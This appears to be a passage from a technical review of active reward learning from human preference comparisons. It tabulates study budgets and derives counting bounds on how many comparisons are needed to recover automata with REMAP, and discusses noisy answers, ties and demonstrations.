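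If the designer can't supply features, a neural network has to learn them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) used networks with more than 4,000 parameters and tracked uncertainty in only 200 combinations of them. The learner received 68 answers about short segments of simulated robot movement, the first eight before it began choosing questions. Roughly 5% to 15% of the answers were wrong. In one set of tests, the trained models gave the true answer an average probability of about 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

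Their own method did about as well with random questions as with questions chosen by information gain. On real answers from many different people, none of the five methods they tested fitted well, and choosing questions did not beat asking at random. They suspect the annotators had different preferences, which no single reward can fit.

| Study | Who answered | Features | Comparisons per task | Result |
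|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues, first study | 15 people | 3 | 15, plus a demonstration | rated better than five demonstrations |
| Bıyık and colleagues, second study | 15 and 12 people | 3 or 4 | 30, half by each criterion | information gain rated easier |
| Tung and colleagues, 2026 | 25 people | 4 and 5 | 6 | correlation 0.97 and 0.78 |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 people | 8, one unclear | 10 | both changes improved the reward |
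| Mahmud and colleagues | simulation | 10 and 5 | 5 | 85–88% and 83–92% of preferences predicted |
| Zhou and Biyik | simulation | none given | 68 | probability of true answer about 0.75–0.80 |

### What these budgets would buy for an automaton

None of these studies used people's comparisons to learn an automaton or a temporal-logic formula (a rule about the order of events). The tile-crossing robot of Shah and colleagues did learn an automaton from comparisons, but a program answered them. The next table is therefore an extrapolation. For each number of comparisons that people answered, it gives the number of states in the largest automaton that the same number of comparisons could recover. The 80 comparisons are the total for one participant in the study by Merker and colleagues.

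| Comparisons | Counting bound, 2 letters | Counting bound, 4 letters | Counting bound, 4 letters, forced choice | Smallest REMAP table, 2 letters | Smallest REMAP table, 4 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 30 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 80 | 26 | 11 | 8 | 15 | 7 |

The counting bound assumes that a three-way answer gives at most log₂ 3 bits and a forced choice at most one bit. No learner that uses only comparisons can beat the counts in these columns for every machine of the given size, and a practical learner will need more.

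The last two columns assume that REMAP builds the smallest table that can separate n states with two outputs. Such a table needs c = ⌈log₂ n⌉ columns, because c yes-or-no entries can distinguish at most 2^c rows. It contains n + c((k − 1)n + 1) distinct sequences. For the coffee machine, this gives 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 sequences, the same number as in the actual run, which took 10 comparisons. So a person could teach the coffee machine by answering as many questions as the participants of Merker and colleagues did for one task.

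REMAP's fitted curve gives too few comparisons for tables this small, so the columns use the minimum, which is one fewer than the number of sequences. The curve is usable for larger tables, where it gives about 140 comparisons for the 135 sequences in the task of bringing paper to a desk, and about 760 for the 567 sequences in the smallest table for six states and 32 letters. People made 8.7 comparisons a minute in the study of ratings cited in the first section. At that rate, 140 comparisons would take about 16 minutes and 760 would take nearly an hour and a half.

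All of these figures assume that every answer is correct. The REMAP columns also assume that someone supplies counterexamples at no cost.

### Where the conversion may be too gloomy

The counting bound assumes every transition is unknown, but a designer usually knows some of them. If the effects of three of the four letters are known, the bound for six states falls from 30 comparisons to 10. The questions then focus on what is still unclear, as in the study by Merker and colleagues.

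A description in words could narrow the choice further. Suppose a language model turned a person's description of a task into 1,000 candidate machines, including the right one. Seven three-way comparisons could be enough to find it if each divided the remaining candidates evenly. Mahmud and colleagues showed a gain of this kind for weights. However, a wrong description could leave the right machine off the list.

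Demonstrations can also replace many questions. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, one demonstration and 10 comparisons did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. A demonstration would save far more questions for the combination lock, because it contains the code.

The alphabet may also be smaller than the number of propositions allows. If only one event can occur at a time, the table for the paper task has 45 sequences, which take at least 44 comparisons. That is still more than anyone answered for a single task in these studies, but fewer than the 80 that some participants answered in total.

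### Where it may be too hopeful

People sometimes answer wrongly, which loses more information than skipping those questions would. If one forced choice in ten is wrong, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, and 30 answers carry at most about 16. With four letters, this lowers the forced-choice bound from four states to three. A method that learns weights can tolerate such errors because it treats each answer as evidence that may be wrong, whereas REMAP treats every answer as correct.

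Several people could answer more questions than one person, but they would have to agree on the task. Zhou and Biyik found a poor fit with crowd-sourced answers, which suggests that different people may not always agree on it.

The studies with people mostly used forced choices, which suit rewards that are weighted sums because two trajectories rarely have exactly the same return. In an automaton with sparse rewards, most pairs tie. If 85% of sequences have output 0 and the rest have output 1, a three-way comparison of two random sequences gives about 1.07 bits, while a forced choice gives 0.26 bits if the person picks at random when the outputs are equal. Thirty such forced choices give fewer than 8 bits, enough for at most a two-state automaton with four letters. Adding an "equal" button would recover much of the lost information, and in the simulations of Bıyık and colleagues an "about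 equal" option also reduced the number of wrong answers.

The least realistic assumption is that the learner gets counterexamples without using any comparisons. Otherwise, it has to test its hypotheses on random sequences, which takes up to 654 comparisons for six states at the tolerances used earlier. That is about 22 times the most that anyone in these studies answered for one task.
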